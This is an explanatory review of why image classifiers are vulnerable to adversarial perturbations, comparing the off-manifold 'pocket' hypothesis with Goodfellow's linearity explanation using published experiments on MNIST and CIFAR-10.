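# What image classifiers predict along adversarial directions and away from the data manifold

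## Adversarial perturbations, the data manifold and the claim in dispute

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice makes a neural network mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) described the effect in deep networks, and researchers have argued about its cause ever since.

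According to one common explanation, natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible images, and a classifier learns sensible answers only there. The perturbation supposedly moves the image far outside that part, where the predicted class changes quickly and means nothing. This explanation combines several claims, and some of them could be true while others are false.

### From pixels to confidence

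A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. An image is therefore a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and all possible images together form a cube with sides of length 1.

The classifier is a function on this space. It takes the n numbers of an image x and returns one raw score, or logit, for each of K classes: z₁(x), …, z_K(x). The class with the highest logit is the predicted class. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

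pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The results are positive and add up to 1. Confidence is the probability that the predicted class gets.

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so only the gaps between logits matter. With two classes and a gap g, the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−g)). A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.881, a gap of 5 gives 0.993 and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. With ten classes, a leading logit that is 5 above each of the other nine gives 0.943. Confidence therefore levels off near 1, although the gap can grow without limit. Confidence also doesn't measure how familiar the input is. Softmax divides the probability among the available classes, with no option for "none of these", so random static gets ten probabilities that add up to 1, just as a photograph does.

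*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) states that standard networks, which are trained only on clean data, often have a confidence of 95% or more on CIFAR-10, while robust networks reach 60% to 70% on test images that they classify correctly. Networks are usually made robust by adversarial training, which means training on adversarially perturbed inputs that keep their correct labels.

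The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal. It divides the input space into decision regions, which are connected sets of inputs that receive the same predicted class. One class may have many separate regions. Confidence cannot exceed 0.5 on the boundary, so any continuous path from a confident "cat" to a confident "dog" must pass through a stretch of low confidence, although that stretch can be very short.

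### Perturbations and their size

Suppose an image x has the correct class y. A perturbation r is adversarial if r is small, the classifier assigns x + r to a class other than y, and y is still the correct class. Szegedy and colleagues also required x + r to stay inside the pixel cube. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, insists that the new prediction must be wrong according to the true label, not just different from the old one. For example, if someone redraws a 5 until it is a 6 and the classifier labels it "6", the classifier has made no error.

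Whether a perturbation r is small depends on how it is measured. The max norm of r is the largest change to any single pixel value. The Euclidean norm is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, chose the max norm because 8-bit images discard anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to smaller differences. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call the choice reasonable but arbitrary. Changing one corner pixel by a fixed amount gives the same max norm as changing every pixel by that amount, but a person would not regard the two changes as equally large.

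Goodfellow and colleagues also introduced the attack that most of this literature starts from, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

r = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, which training reduces and which is high when the network gives the correct class y a low probability, and θ is the network's weights. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so it changes every pixel value by the same amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. For a linear two-class model, this is exactly the most damaging perturbation with max norm ε. For a deep network it is an approximation, because the gradient at x describes the loss only near x. Later attacks such as projected gradient descent (PGD) take many small steps, recompute the gradient at each one, and pull the result back whenever the total perturbation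 exceeds the allowed size.

The direction in which a perturbation points, whatever its length, is an adversarial direction.

Max-norm budgets look tiny, so it helps to convert them to Euclidean lengths. If each of n values moves by ε, the length of the move is ε√n. On CIFAR-10, a typical budget of 8/255, about 0.031, gives a length of 1.74, while opposite corners of the pixel cube are √3,072 = 55.4 apart. The table converts the budgets that Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) used in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* on three standard datasets (MNIST contains handwritten digits, ImageNet larger photographs).

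| Dataset | Values per image | Max-norm budget | Euclidean length at full budget | Corner to opposite corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 55.4 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.09 | 388 |

On CIFAR-10 the perturbation is about 3% as long as the cube's diagonal. Two images of random noise would typically lie about 22.6 apart, thirteen times the length of the perturbation. Adversarial perturbations are therefore small compared with the cube. If they carry an image "far" from anything, the distance must be large compared with something else, and the usual candidate is the data manifold.

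### The data manifold and its stand-ins

A manifold is a space that looks flat when one zooms in far enough. The surface of a sphere, for example, is a two-dimensional manifold inside three-dimensional space. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) describes the manifold hypothesis as the idea that data points which seem high-dimensional can be described by a low-dimensional manifold within the larger space, and warns that machine learning uses the word "manifold" loosely. The hypothesis is appealing for images because a random point in the pixel cube is static, while photographs of a face differ in comparatively few ways, such as pose, lighting and expression. According to *3L-D* (2026), a paper on low-light photography, the dimension of the manifold reflects the number of such independent factors.

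Even the intrinsic dimension is hard to estimate. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight estimators on 698 pictures of a sculpted face that differ only in camera position (two factors) and lighting (one), so the answer should be 3. Seven estimators gave values between 3.5 and about 10, and the eighth gave 25.7. On 6,742 MNIST images of the digit 1, the same seven gave values from about 8 to 15, and the eighth gave 84.7.

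*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites evidence that common image datasets lie on a union of disconnected manifolds, roughly one per class, with different dimensions. If so, any path from one class to another, such as from a real 3 to a real 8, must leave the data manifolds.

Moving on-manifold means moving along the manifold, and moving off-manifold means moving away from it. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) makes this distinction exact. At a point on a d-dimensional manifold in D-dimensional space, there are d independent tangent directions, which run along the manifold, and D − d independent normal directions, which are perpendicular to it. Any short perturbation is the sum of a tangent part and a normal part, whose squared lengths add up to the squared length of the whole perturbation.

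There are far more normal directions than tangent ones. If the CIFAR-10 manifold has between 30 and 300 dimensions, a random perturbation has on average only 1% to 10% of its squared length along the manifold. Almost any perturbation is therefore mostly off-manifold, so we learn very little from finding that adversarial ones are too unless we compare them with random ones. Testing tangent and normal directions separately can also miss adversarial perturbations. Zhang and colleagues constructed a sequence of classifiers for which no tangent perturbation within the budget succeeds and the share of inputs vulnerable to a purely normal one shrinks to zero, but every input has an adversarial perturbation that combines the two.

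All of this requires a manifold to measure against, but the manifold of natural images is unknown, so every measurement uses a stand-in. A dataset is a finite set of points, many different surfaces pass close to all of them, and no formula defines which pixel patterns count as natural images.

The simplest stand-in for the data manifold uses principal components. Xiao and colleagues find the directions in which the training images of one class vary most and treat them as the manifold. The directions of least variation count as off-manifold. This surface is flat, and the researcher has to choose how many directions to keep. *GeoDetect* (2026) applies a similar idea to the internal representations of models that handle images and text together. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) uses a more local version for handwritten characters, the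 flat subspace that an image's 50 nearest neighbours span around it.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into k numbers and rebuilds the image from them, so its possible outputs form a curved surface of at most k dimensions. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) use such surfaces in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, with k typically ten to a hundred times smaller than n, and concede that their surfaces may overestimate the manifold's true dimension. With a generative model, which turns a short latent code into an image, an attacker can perturb the code instead of the pixels. Stutz and colleagues train one such model per class so that perturbing the code should not change the correct label. They acknowledge that some outputs, such as a misshapen "A", are strictly speaking not on the true manifold.

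The manifold is known only for synthetic data. Stutz and colleagues made such a dataset by applying known shifts, shears, scalings and rotations to the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. Distance to the manifold is then well defined, but letters on a blank background are very different from photographs. If a result appears with one stand-in for the manifold but not with another, it may well be due to the choice of stand-in.

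### Rays, linear regions and clipping

Much of the disagreement is about what happens farther along an adversarial direction. A ray is the set of inputs x + s·d at distance s from x along a fixed unit direction d. For an FGSM direction, every component of d is +1/√n or −1/√n, so on CIFAR-10 the point s = 1.74 corresponds to the 8/255 budget.

Many image classifiers are piecewise linear. They consist of linear steps and simple switching units, most commonly the ReLU, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A linear region is a set of inputs on which no unit switches, so the whole network acts as one affine function (a matrix multiplication plus a constant). Within a region, each logit is a straight-line function of s. The slopes can change where the ray enters the next region, but the logits do not jump. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the ten logits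 of an MNIST network along an FGSM ray and found them "conspicuously piecewise linear".

Suppose, in a made-up example with two classes, that the right class's logit starts 5 above the wrong class's and this lead falls by 4 per unit of distance along the ray. The ray crosses the decision boundary at s = 1.25. At s = 1.74 the wrong class leads by 1.96, with confidence 0.88, and at s = 3 it leads by 7, with confidence 0.999. If the slopes stay the same, confidence in the wrong class keeps rising. If they change as the ray passes through new linear regions, the lead may shrink again or, in a classifier with more classes, a third class may take over. Within a single linear region, each logit is a straight line along the ray. Two straight lines cross at most once, so with ten classes the predicted class can change at most nine times before the ray enters another region.

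Rays also leave the pixel cube, often almost at once. A black MNIST background pixel has the value 0, so any decrease makes it negative. Beyond s = 55.4 on a CIFAR-10 FGSM ray, every value has moved by more than 1, so none of the 3,072 values is valid. The network still computes logits for such inputs, but they are not images. Experimenters can instead clip the input by setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Clipping keeps the input a valid image, but the path bends each time a pixel value reaches its limit, and a clipped FGSM path ends at a corner of the cube. A theorem about s going to infinity therefore concerns inputs that no camera could produce, and clipped experiments don't follow the straight path it describes.

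### Four questions

The disputed account is easy to find in print. *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (2019) lists among the standard explanations that adversarial examples "lie far away from the data manifold", and notes that it inspired defences which project inputs back to the nearest point of a learned manifold. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) still describes attacks as drifting into "undefined 'off-manifold' regions". The account comes apart into four questions:

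1. How far from the manifold do adversarial perturbations go, compared with their own length and with the distances between images?
2. Does confidence keep rising along the ray, or does it level off or fall?
3. How often does the predicted class change as the distance grows?
4. Do the predictions out there carry any meaning, in the sense that they depend on something real about the data or the classes?

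Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, a perturbation could stay very close to the manifold and still produce a meaningless prediction. A ray could also stay in one decision region for a very long distance, with confidence close to 1, even though a person would call the inputs along it static.

*Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) reviews six hypotheses about why adversarial examples exist and finds none that the field fully accepts. Three geometrical views bear most directly on the four questions. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in low-probability pockets, scattered so densely that one lies near virtually every image. Goodfellow and colleagues hold that they fill broad regions where predictions are consistently wrong, because networks behave almost linearly. Shamir and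 colleagues, with Tanay and Griffin as forerunners, hold that the decision boundary runs close alongside the data manifold, so a very short step off the manifold is enough to cross the boundary.

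## The view that adversarial examples lie in irregular regions off the manifold

The pocket hypothesis came with the discovery of adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues started from an assumption common in computer vision, that a network which labels an image correctly will also label correctly any image close enough to it. To test this, they looked for the shortest perturbation r that makes a network assign x + r to a chosen wrong class l. An exact search is too hard, so they minimised

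c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

while keeping x + r inside the pixel cube. The loss here is computed for the wrong class l, and c sets how much the length of r counts.

The search succeeded on every image tested, with every network. On MNIST, changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel, a Euclidean length of about 1.6, made one small network misclassify every training image. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as long, caused no errors on the same images. Noise of 0.3 per pixel, with a length of 8.4, caused errors on 5% of them.

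Misclassified inputs therefore lay very close to every image, but adding random noise almost never produced one. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as "low-probability (high-dimensional) 'pockets' in the manifold" that are hard to find by sampling around an image, and suggested that the examples are nonetheless "dense (much like the rational numbers)". Rational numbers lie arbitrarily close to every real number, yet a number drawn at random from an interval is rational with probability zero.

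Tanay and Griffin turned the comparison into a classifier that labels irrational numbers correctly as positive or negative and labels every rational number incorrectly. It is always right on randomly drawn numbers, yet each of them has an adversarial example arbitrarily close to it. Tanay and Griffin then asked why a deep network would learn such a rule, and *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) raises the same question.

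The comparison with the rational numbers can't be literally true, because every pocket has some volume and the set of rational numbers has none. A network's logits vary continuously with the input, so if the wrong class has a strictly higher logit than the correct class at one point, it also does throughout some small ball around that point. The looser idea that pockets are small and that one lies near almost every image could still be true. Szegedy and colleagues claimed little more than this, and admitted that they had no "deep understanding" of how often adversarial examples appear. They wrote of pockets in "the manifold represented by the network", which is not the data manifold. The claim that the pockets lie off the data manifold came later.

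### Why rarity under random noise doesn't show that there are pockets

The main evidence that adversarial examples lie in small pockets was that random noise misses them. But in high dimensions, random noise also misses a large, flat region of inputs the classifier gets wrong.

Suppose a flat decision boundary lies at distance 1 from a CIFAR-10 image, and the classifier mislabels everything beyond it. A random perturbation of length 5 is spread over 3,072 dimensions, so it typically moves the image only 5/√3,072 ≈ 0.09 towards or away from the boundary. The chance that it crosses is less than one in 10²⁸. Random samples around the image would therefore almost never land in the misclassified region, even though it fills half the space.

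Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, prove that this probability shrinks exponentially with the dimension. They also measured the effect in networks that each separate two CIFAR-10 classes. For the median pair of classes, a gradient-based attack succeeded on 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of those images, up to five times as long as the adversarial one, and only 2.6% of the images changed class under any of them. With perturbations up to ten times as long, the share rose to 41%.

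That last figure is far too high for a single flat boundary, which would give roughly one image in 30,000. The real boundaries may therefore curve or approach the image from several sides, which would give some support to the view that these regions are irregular. But the attack searched along only one direction per image, so the nearest boundary may also have been closer than the attack recorded, making it easier for noise to reach.

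### The argument from unconstrained regions

The best case for irregular regions comes from how networks learn. It has five steps:

1. Natural images lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the pixel space.
2. Standard training computes the loss only at the training images, so it constrains the network only on and near that manifold.
3. A large network can represent almost any function, so many functions fit the training images equally well and differ elsewhere.
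4. The decision boundaries off the manifold may therefore lie anywhere, including very close to the data.
5. The boundaries there are in fact irregular, the predicted class changes quickly, and the labels mean nothing.

The first step is the manifold hypothesis. The second and third are well supported, and even Goodfellow and colleagues, who reject the pocket hypothesis, accept much of both. They point out that standard training does not require a network to resist adversarial examples, and they cite the theorem that a network with one sufficiently large hidden layer can approximate any function. They also compare a trained classifier to a "Potemkin village" because it looks convincing on natural data but is exposed as a fake at points of low probability.

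The fifth step is an assumption. The fourth is about all the functions that would fit the data, but training produces only one of them, and which one depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser. That function can be very simple even in regions where the data don't constrain it.

For example, suppose all the data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, with class A to the right of zero and class B to the left. Consider two classifiers that answer A when their score is positive:

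- score 1: x − 10y
- score 2: x + 2 sin(50y)

On the axis y is 0, so both scores equal x and both classifiers are always right. On the path straight up from the point (1, 0), off the data, the first classifier switches to B at a distance of 0.1 and never switches again. The second switches to B at 0.073 and back to A at 0.115, and it goes on switching about 16 times per unit of distance. Both are vulnerable to tiny off-manifold perturbations, and we can't distinguish them using the training data, but only the second is irregular. We have to examine real networks to find out which classifier they resemble.

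### Feinman and colleagues' three cases and their detector

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) explicitly assumed that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, and built a detector on that assumption. They reason that moving along the manifold can change an image's true class, while an adversarial perturbation doesn't, so the perturbation must push the image off the manifold. This doesn't quite follow, because a short move along the manifold can also leave the true class unchanged.

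Each class has its own part of the manifold, which they call a submanifold. An adversarial example that the network assigns to a wrong class can then be in one of three places:

1. far from the wrong class's submanifold;
2. near that submanifold but not on it, and far from the decision boundary;
3. near both that submanifold and the decision boundary.

They illustrate the second case with a pocket like the one Szegedy and colleagues proposed, and expect it to be hard to detect.

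Their detector combines two measurements using logistic regression. The first is a density estimate, which compares the input's activations in the last hidden layer with those of the training images in the predicted class. A low density means that the input is far from that class. The second is model uncertainty, which is used for inputs that lie too close to the wrong class to have a low density. The detector estimates it by running the network 50 times with dropout, which switches off a different random set of units each time, and measuring how much the outputs vary.

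The negative examples were clean images and images with random noise as large as the adversarial perturbations. Feinman and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the detector ranks a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random negative one. Guessing gives 50%. The detector scored 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

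Their results for an iterative attack on CIFAR-10 are more informative about irregularity than the detector's overall score. They ran two versions of the attack and compared each adversarial example with its original image.

| Version of the attack | Average Euclidean length | Uncertainty rose | Density fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first wrong answer | 0.48 | 83.4% of images | 76.4% of images |
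| Continues well past the boundary | 2.14 | 4.0% of images | 98.8% of images |

The longer attack almost always lowered density, which supports the claim that these inputs are unlike the training data. It raised uncertainty for only 4% of the images, which counts against the claim that the regions are irregular. If the labels there depended on chance details of particular weights, switching off random units should often change them, but the outputs usually varied no more than they had on the clean image. The pattern was weaker on MNIST, where the longer attack raised uncertainty for 60.7% of images.

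Malinin and Gales (2018) note in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* that attacks designed to evade such detectors later fooled many of them. A detector's success therefore shows where ordinary attacks tend to end up, not where all adversarial examples must lie.

Synthetic data give firmer evidence about where adversarial examples lie, because the manifold is known. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) used 66 million training samples from a known generator and found that ordinary adversarial examples were certainly off the manifold. Restricting the attack to the manifold made it over 90% less effective. But *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) found adversarial examples on the manifold itself, using data on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. For natural images, the survey *Adversarial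 Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) found no evidence that adversarial examples lie off the manifold. Leaving the manifold is therefore common in at least some settings, but an example can be adversarial without doing so.

### Has anyone measured the "pathological" surfaces?

Sutton and colleagues summarise a stronger version of the view, in which an attack moves the input at right angles to the data manifold, into a region where no training data could have come from and the decision surfaces are "relatively pathological". They credit this explanation to Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) and mention it as one of several existing explanations, but don't test it.

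Khoury and Hadfield-Menell base their argument on the number of directions that lead off the manifold. To resist every perturbation up to length ε, a classifier must be right throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold, and this tube has as many dimensions as the input space. Because most of those dimensions lead off the manifold, a classifier can be right everywhere on the manifold and still misclassify many points close to it. This can happen whether the decision boundary is smooth or jagged, and they state that their framework makes no assumptions about the boundary's shape.

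One of their results counts against inferring that a classifier's predictions are irregular off the manifold because the training data don't constrain them there. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training image, also has no training data off the manifold. Yet they prove that it is robust when the training images cover the manifold densely enough, because of the shape the algorithm gives its boundaries away from the data.

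Malinin and Gales give a more cautious account. Decision boundaries extend beyond the manifold, so an image that is far from any boundary along the manifold may be close to one off it. They call a standard network's behaviour off the manifold "unspecified" and say the network may be either confident or uncertain there.

Their remedy is a prior network, which specifies that behaviour. It outputs a distribution over sets of class probabilities, rather than a single set. The distribution is narrow when the network is confident and flat when the input is unfamiliar. They trained it to be confident on CIFAR-10 images and uncertain on images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes. A second version was also trained to be uncertain on FGSM examples. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the predicted class and escaped detection. Iterative attacks succeeded more than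 90% of the time against a standard network, with or without dropout. They succeeded up to 80% of the time against the first prior network and at most 15% against the second.

Malinin and Gales take their results as a sign that the manifold explanation is correct. The results show that a network's behaviour on perturbed inputs depends on whether training covered such inputs, but this would also be true if its behaviour on inputs outside the training were smooth. As in Feinman and colleagues' experiment, the standard network was less uncertain on images produced by iterative attacks than on real images.

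Szegedy and colleagues came closest to measuring instability directly. They calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, could stretch the difference between two inputs. Leaving aside the normalisation layers, the bounds for the eight layers multiply to about 790,000. This would allow extremely erratic behaviour, but they warned that a large bound does not imply that adversarial examples exist. None of these results shows how often the predicted class changes off the manifold, and the irregularity is inferred from the lack of training data there.

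### What the view predicts

If the regions off the manifold are irregular, an experiment should find that the predicted class changes repeatedly, at short intervals, along a ray that leaves the manifold. A single change wouldn't be enough to show irregularity, since the ray has to cross at least one class boundary to reach an adversarial example.

If an adversarial example sits in a small pocket, a little random noise should also often move it out and change its predicted label. A fair test has to start well past the decision boundary, because random noise is as likely to push an example one way as the other, so one that has only just crossed even a flat boundary will fall back about half the time.

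Finally, on this view, separately trained networks should rarely agree on inputs off the manifold, because the labels there would depend on accidents such as the starting weights. Malinin and Gales found something like this for attacks built to evade detection, which failed on networks trained from other starting weights. Ordinary adversarial examples fit the prediction less well, since Szegedy and colleagues had already found that many of them also fool other networks. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) reported that many adversarial images lie in relatively dense regions of the pixel space, and *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) treats this finding as evidence against the pocket hypothesis.

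## The view that adversarial examples lie in broad regions of stable wrong predictions

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, which is almost the opposite of the pocket hypothesis, in which they are too irregular. A linear classifier has one flat boundary between two classes and gives the same answer for everything beyond that boundary, however far away. If deep networks behave roughly like this, an adversarial perturbation moves an image into a broad region of stable wrong predictions, where confidence in the wrong class rises with distance from the boundary.

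### How many small changes add up

Consider a linear model with two classes. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, and the sign of the total w·x decides the class. A perturbation η changes the total by w·η:

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

If the attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε, the most damaging choice is to move every value by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. All the small changes then push the total the same way. With n pixel values and an average absolute weight of m, the total changes by

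ε·m·n

An MNIST image has n = 784. With illustrative values of m = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the change is 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. If each pixel value instead moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the typical change is about ε·m·√n = 0.14. The first perturbation has 28 times the typical effect of a random one of the same length.

Suppose the right class leads by 2, which gives it a confidence of 0.881. Random signs typically leave that confidence between about 0.865 and 0.895. The adversarial signs turn the lead into a deficit of 1.92, which gives the wrong class a confidence of 0.872. If the weights are all about the same size, an attacker can change the class by matching only 76% of the adversarial signs. Random signs usually match within a few percentage points of 50%, so they almost never change the class.

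An adversarial perturbation's advantage over random noise grows as √n, where n is the number of input values, reaching about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet with the same change to any single pixel. But to change the prediction, the perturbation must shift the classifier's score by more than the predicted class's original lead, which the formula doesn't determine. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that, for a linear classifier, it is sufficient for the image to lie closer to the classifier's boundary than to the true one. Tanay and Griffin reject the linear explanation partly because high dimension alone doesn't produce adversarial examples.

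### From linear models to deep networks

Deep networks are nonlinear, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts because this makes them easier to train. ReLU units are linear on each side of zero. Maxout units, which Goodfellow and colleagues used in most of their experiments, output the largest of several linear functions. Even networks with S-shaped units usually work best when the units stay in the middle of the curve, where it is almost straight. Goodfellow and colleagues inferred that a perturbation designed for a linear model should also work on a deep network. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) repeat the derivation for linear models but treat the extension to deep networks as one hypothesis among others.

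FGSM tests that inference because it replaces the network's loss with a linear approximation at the original image. At ε = 0.25, it made a maxout network misclassify 89.4% of the MNIST test set, with a mean confidence of 97.6%. At ε = 0.1, on a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% and gave the wrong labels a mean probability of 96.6%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, as a maxout network trained with every MNIST pixel randomly moved by +0.25 or −0.25 still had an error rate of 86.2% under FGSM. This result is consistent with the fact that random noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed weight vector, so it seldom exposes the network to the adversarial direction.

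These perturbations are not small in Euclidean length. Changing each of 784 pixels by 0.25 gives a length of 7, which Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, confirms he typically used on MNIST. By comparison, Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, shows a 4 and a 9 that are only 2.83 apart, and the perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues found had a length of about 1.6. The FGSM inputs that were misclassified with high confidence have therefore probably gone well past the nearest boundary, where confidence should be high under the linear view.

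### The logits along a ray from a handwritten 4

In the experiment most directly relevant to the dispute, Goodfellow and colleagues took a single MNIST image of a 4 and computed its FGSM direction for a maxout network. They then plotted all ten logits as they varied ε over a wide range of positive and negative values.

The classifier was correct only in a narrow range of ε around the original image. Outside that range, it made the same wrong prediction over wide ranges of ε. The logits changed linearly with ε over long stretches and became extreme as the inputs turned into rubbish, images that a person would not assign to any class. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that almost any sufficiently large ε gives an adversarial example if the direction is right.

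The straight segments were long and one class had the highest logit along much of the ray, which counts against the pocket hypothesis. A maxout network is piecewise linear by construction, so its logits along any ray would consist of straight segments even if they formed a jagged zigzag.

The plot covers one image and one network, on a small dataset of simple black-and-white digits. Goodfellow repeated the experiment with a colour photograph of a car, scaling the adversarial perturbation from −10 to +10. *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, his article on common misconceptions, describes the logits as linear far from the data and the predictions there as extreme. The two images show that broad regions of stable error exist along some adversarial directions, but not how common such regions are.

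The original argument depends on the network being approximately linear between the image and the adversarial example, but the plots are straightest farther along the ray. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that FGSM directions cross more linear regions than random directions do, and treats this as refuting the linear explanation. The finding rules out the literal claim that an image and its FGSM example always share a linear region, but it doesn't show whether the slopes change enough between regions to invalidate the approximation.

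### Radial basis function networks and random noise

If linearity causes the confident mistakes, a network without it should not make them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with a radial basis function (RBF) network, in which the response for each class is strong only near a learned centre and falls as the input moves away in any direction. A linear unit responds more strongly the farther an input moves in the direction of its weights, even if the training data contained nothing like that input.

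The classifiers also received 10,000 rubbish inputs of Gaussian noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each of the 784 values. It counted as an error if a classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5.

| MNIST classifier | FGSM error (ε = 0.25) | Mean confidence | Noise samples given a digit | Mean confidence on those samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% | 98.35% | 92.8% |
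| Softmax regression (a linear model) | 99.9% | 79.3% | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% | 0% | none |

The RBF network still misclassified more than half of the adversarial images, but its mean confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. A softmax over ten classes always gives its top class at least 10%, so this network must have computed its probabilities another way, and the 1.2% isn't strictly comparable with the other figures. Even with that caveat, the confident mistakes came from the linear model and the maxout network, although moving an image away from the data was enough to cause errors in all three classifiers.

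RBF networks are not a practical replacement. Shallow ones generalise poorly because they respond only near their centres. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper versions, but every model that resisted adversarial perturbations had high training error.

The noise samples are much farther from real digits than adversarial examples are. A typical sample has a Euclidean length of 28, equal to the diagonal of the pixel cube, and about two thirds of its values are outside the valid range from 0 to 1. In a linear model, doubling the length of an input doubles its effect on the logits, so larger noise produces more confident predictions. A later theorem gives a related result for ReLU networks along rays that go to infinity.

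### What the labels on random noise imply

The maxout network labelled 45.3% of the misclassified noise samples as 5 and none as 8. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network assigned a class to 93.4% of 1,000 noise samples, with a mean confidence of 84.4%. Frog made up 49.7% of those predictions, and the network never predicted airplane, automobile, horse, ship or truck.

Because the noise samples are drawn at random, the share that gets a given label estimates how much of the noise distribution that label covers. On MNIST, confident predictions of 5 cover nearly half of the distribution, and confident predictions of 8 almost certainly cover less than 0.1%. Two noise samples are typically about 40 apart, farther than the opposite corners of the pixel cube, yet the network often gives both the same label. If the space consisted of tiny pockets, each independently assigned one of the ten labels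 with equal probability, each class would get about a tenth of the samples.

A nearly linear function would produce this kind of skew. The logit with the largest weights varies most from one noise sample to the next, so it is often the highest, and a class with small weights and a low constant term may never be predicted. But the skew doesn't prove that the regions are large, because many small regions could account for the same 45.3% if most of them had the label 5. To tell which is the case, an experimenter would have to follow the path from one noise sample labelled 5 to another and check whether the label changes along the way.

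Goodfellow and colleagues also took a single gradient step from noise samples towards a chosen CIFAR-10 class. The step succeeded every time for trucks, a class that the network had never assigned to random noise. The average success rate over all ten classes was 75.3%, and the lowest was 24.7%, for airplanes. Random samples therefore revealed little about nearby regions, since each noise sample tested was within one step of a region that the network confidently classified as truck.

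The most common prediction can also differ between networks. Goodfellow's article mentions a network that classified about 70% of noise samples as horses with high confidence, while the CIFAR-10 network above predicted frog half the time and never predicted horse. Even a very large region can therefore have a label that depends on the network.

### Why different networks make the same mistakes

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another, and the two networks often agree on the wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues considered this the main problem for explanations based on irregularity.

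In their own explanation, a perturbation fools a network if it has a sufficiently positive dot product with the gradient of the loss, so a direction chosen for one network can also work on another whose gradient points roughly the same way. They also expect networks trained on the same task to have similar gradients, because all of them resemble the linear classifier that one would learn from the same data. Goodfellow's 2018 lecture illustrates this with two logistic regression models (linear classifiers for two classes) trained on different subsets of MNIST 3s and 7s. The two models learned similar weights, so they have similar adversarial examples.

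To test the second part, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and gave the ones that fooled it to softmax regression and an RBF network. When each also misclassified an example, softmax regression chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. Choosing at random among the nine wrong digits would give 11%.

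The 84.6% agreement supports the linear view, but the RBF network's results are harder to interpret. It also predicted the same wrong class as softmax regression 53.6% of the time, and Goodfellow and colleagues infer from this that it has a strong linear component. A simpler explanation would be that some digits resemble each other. A distorted 4 looks more like a 9 than like a 0, so two reasonable classifiers that both misclassify it will often agree on 9, whether or not either is linear. This resemblance presumably also explains some of the agreement between the maxout network and softmax regression.

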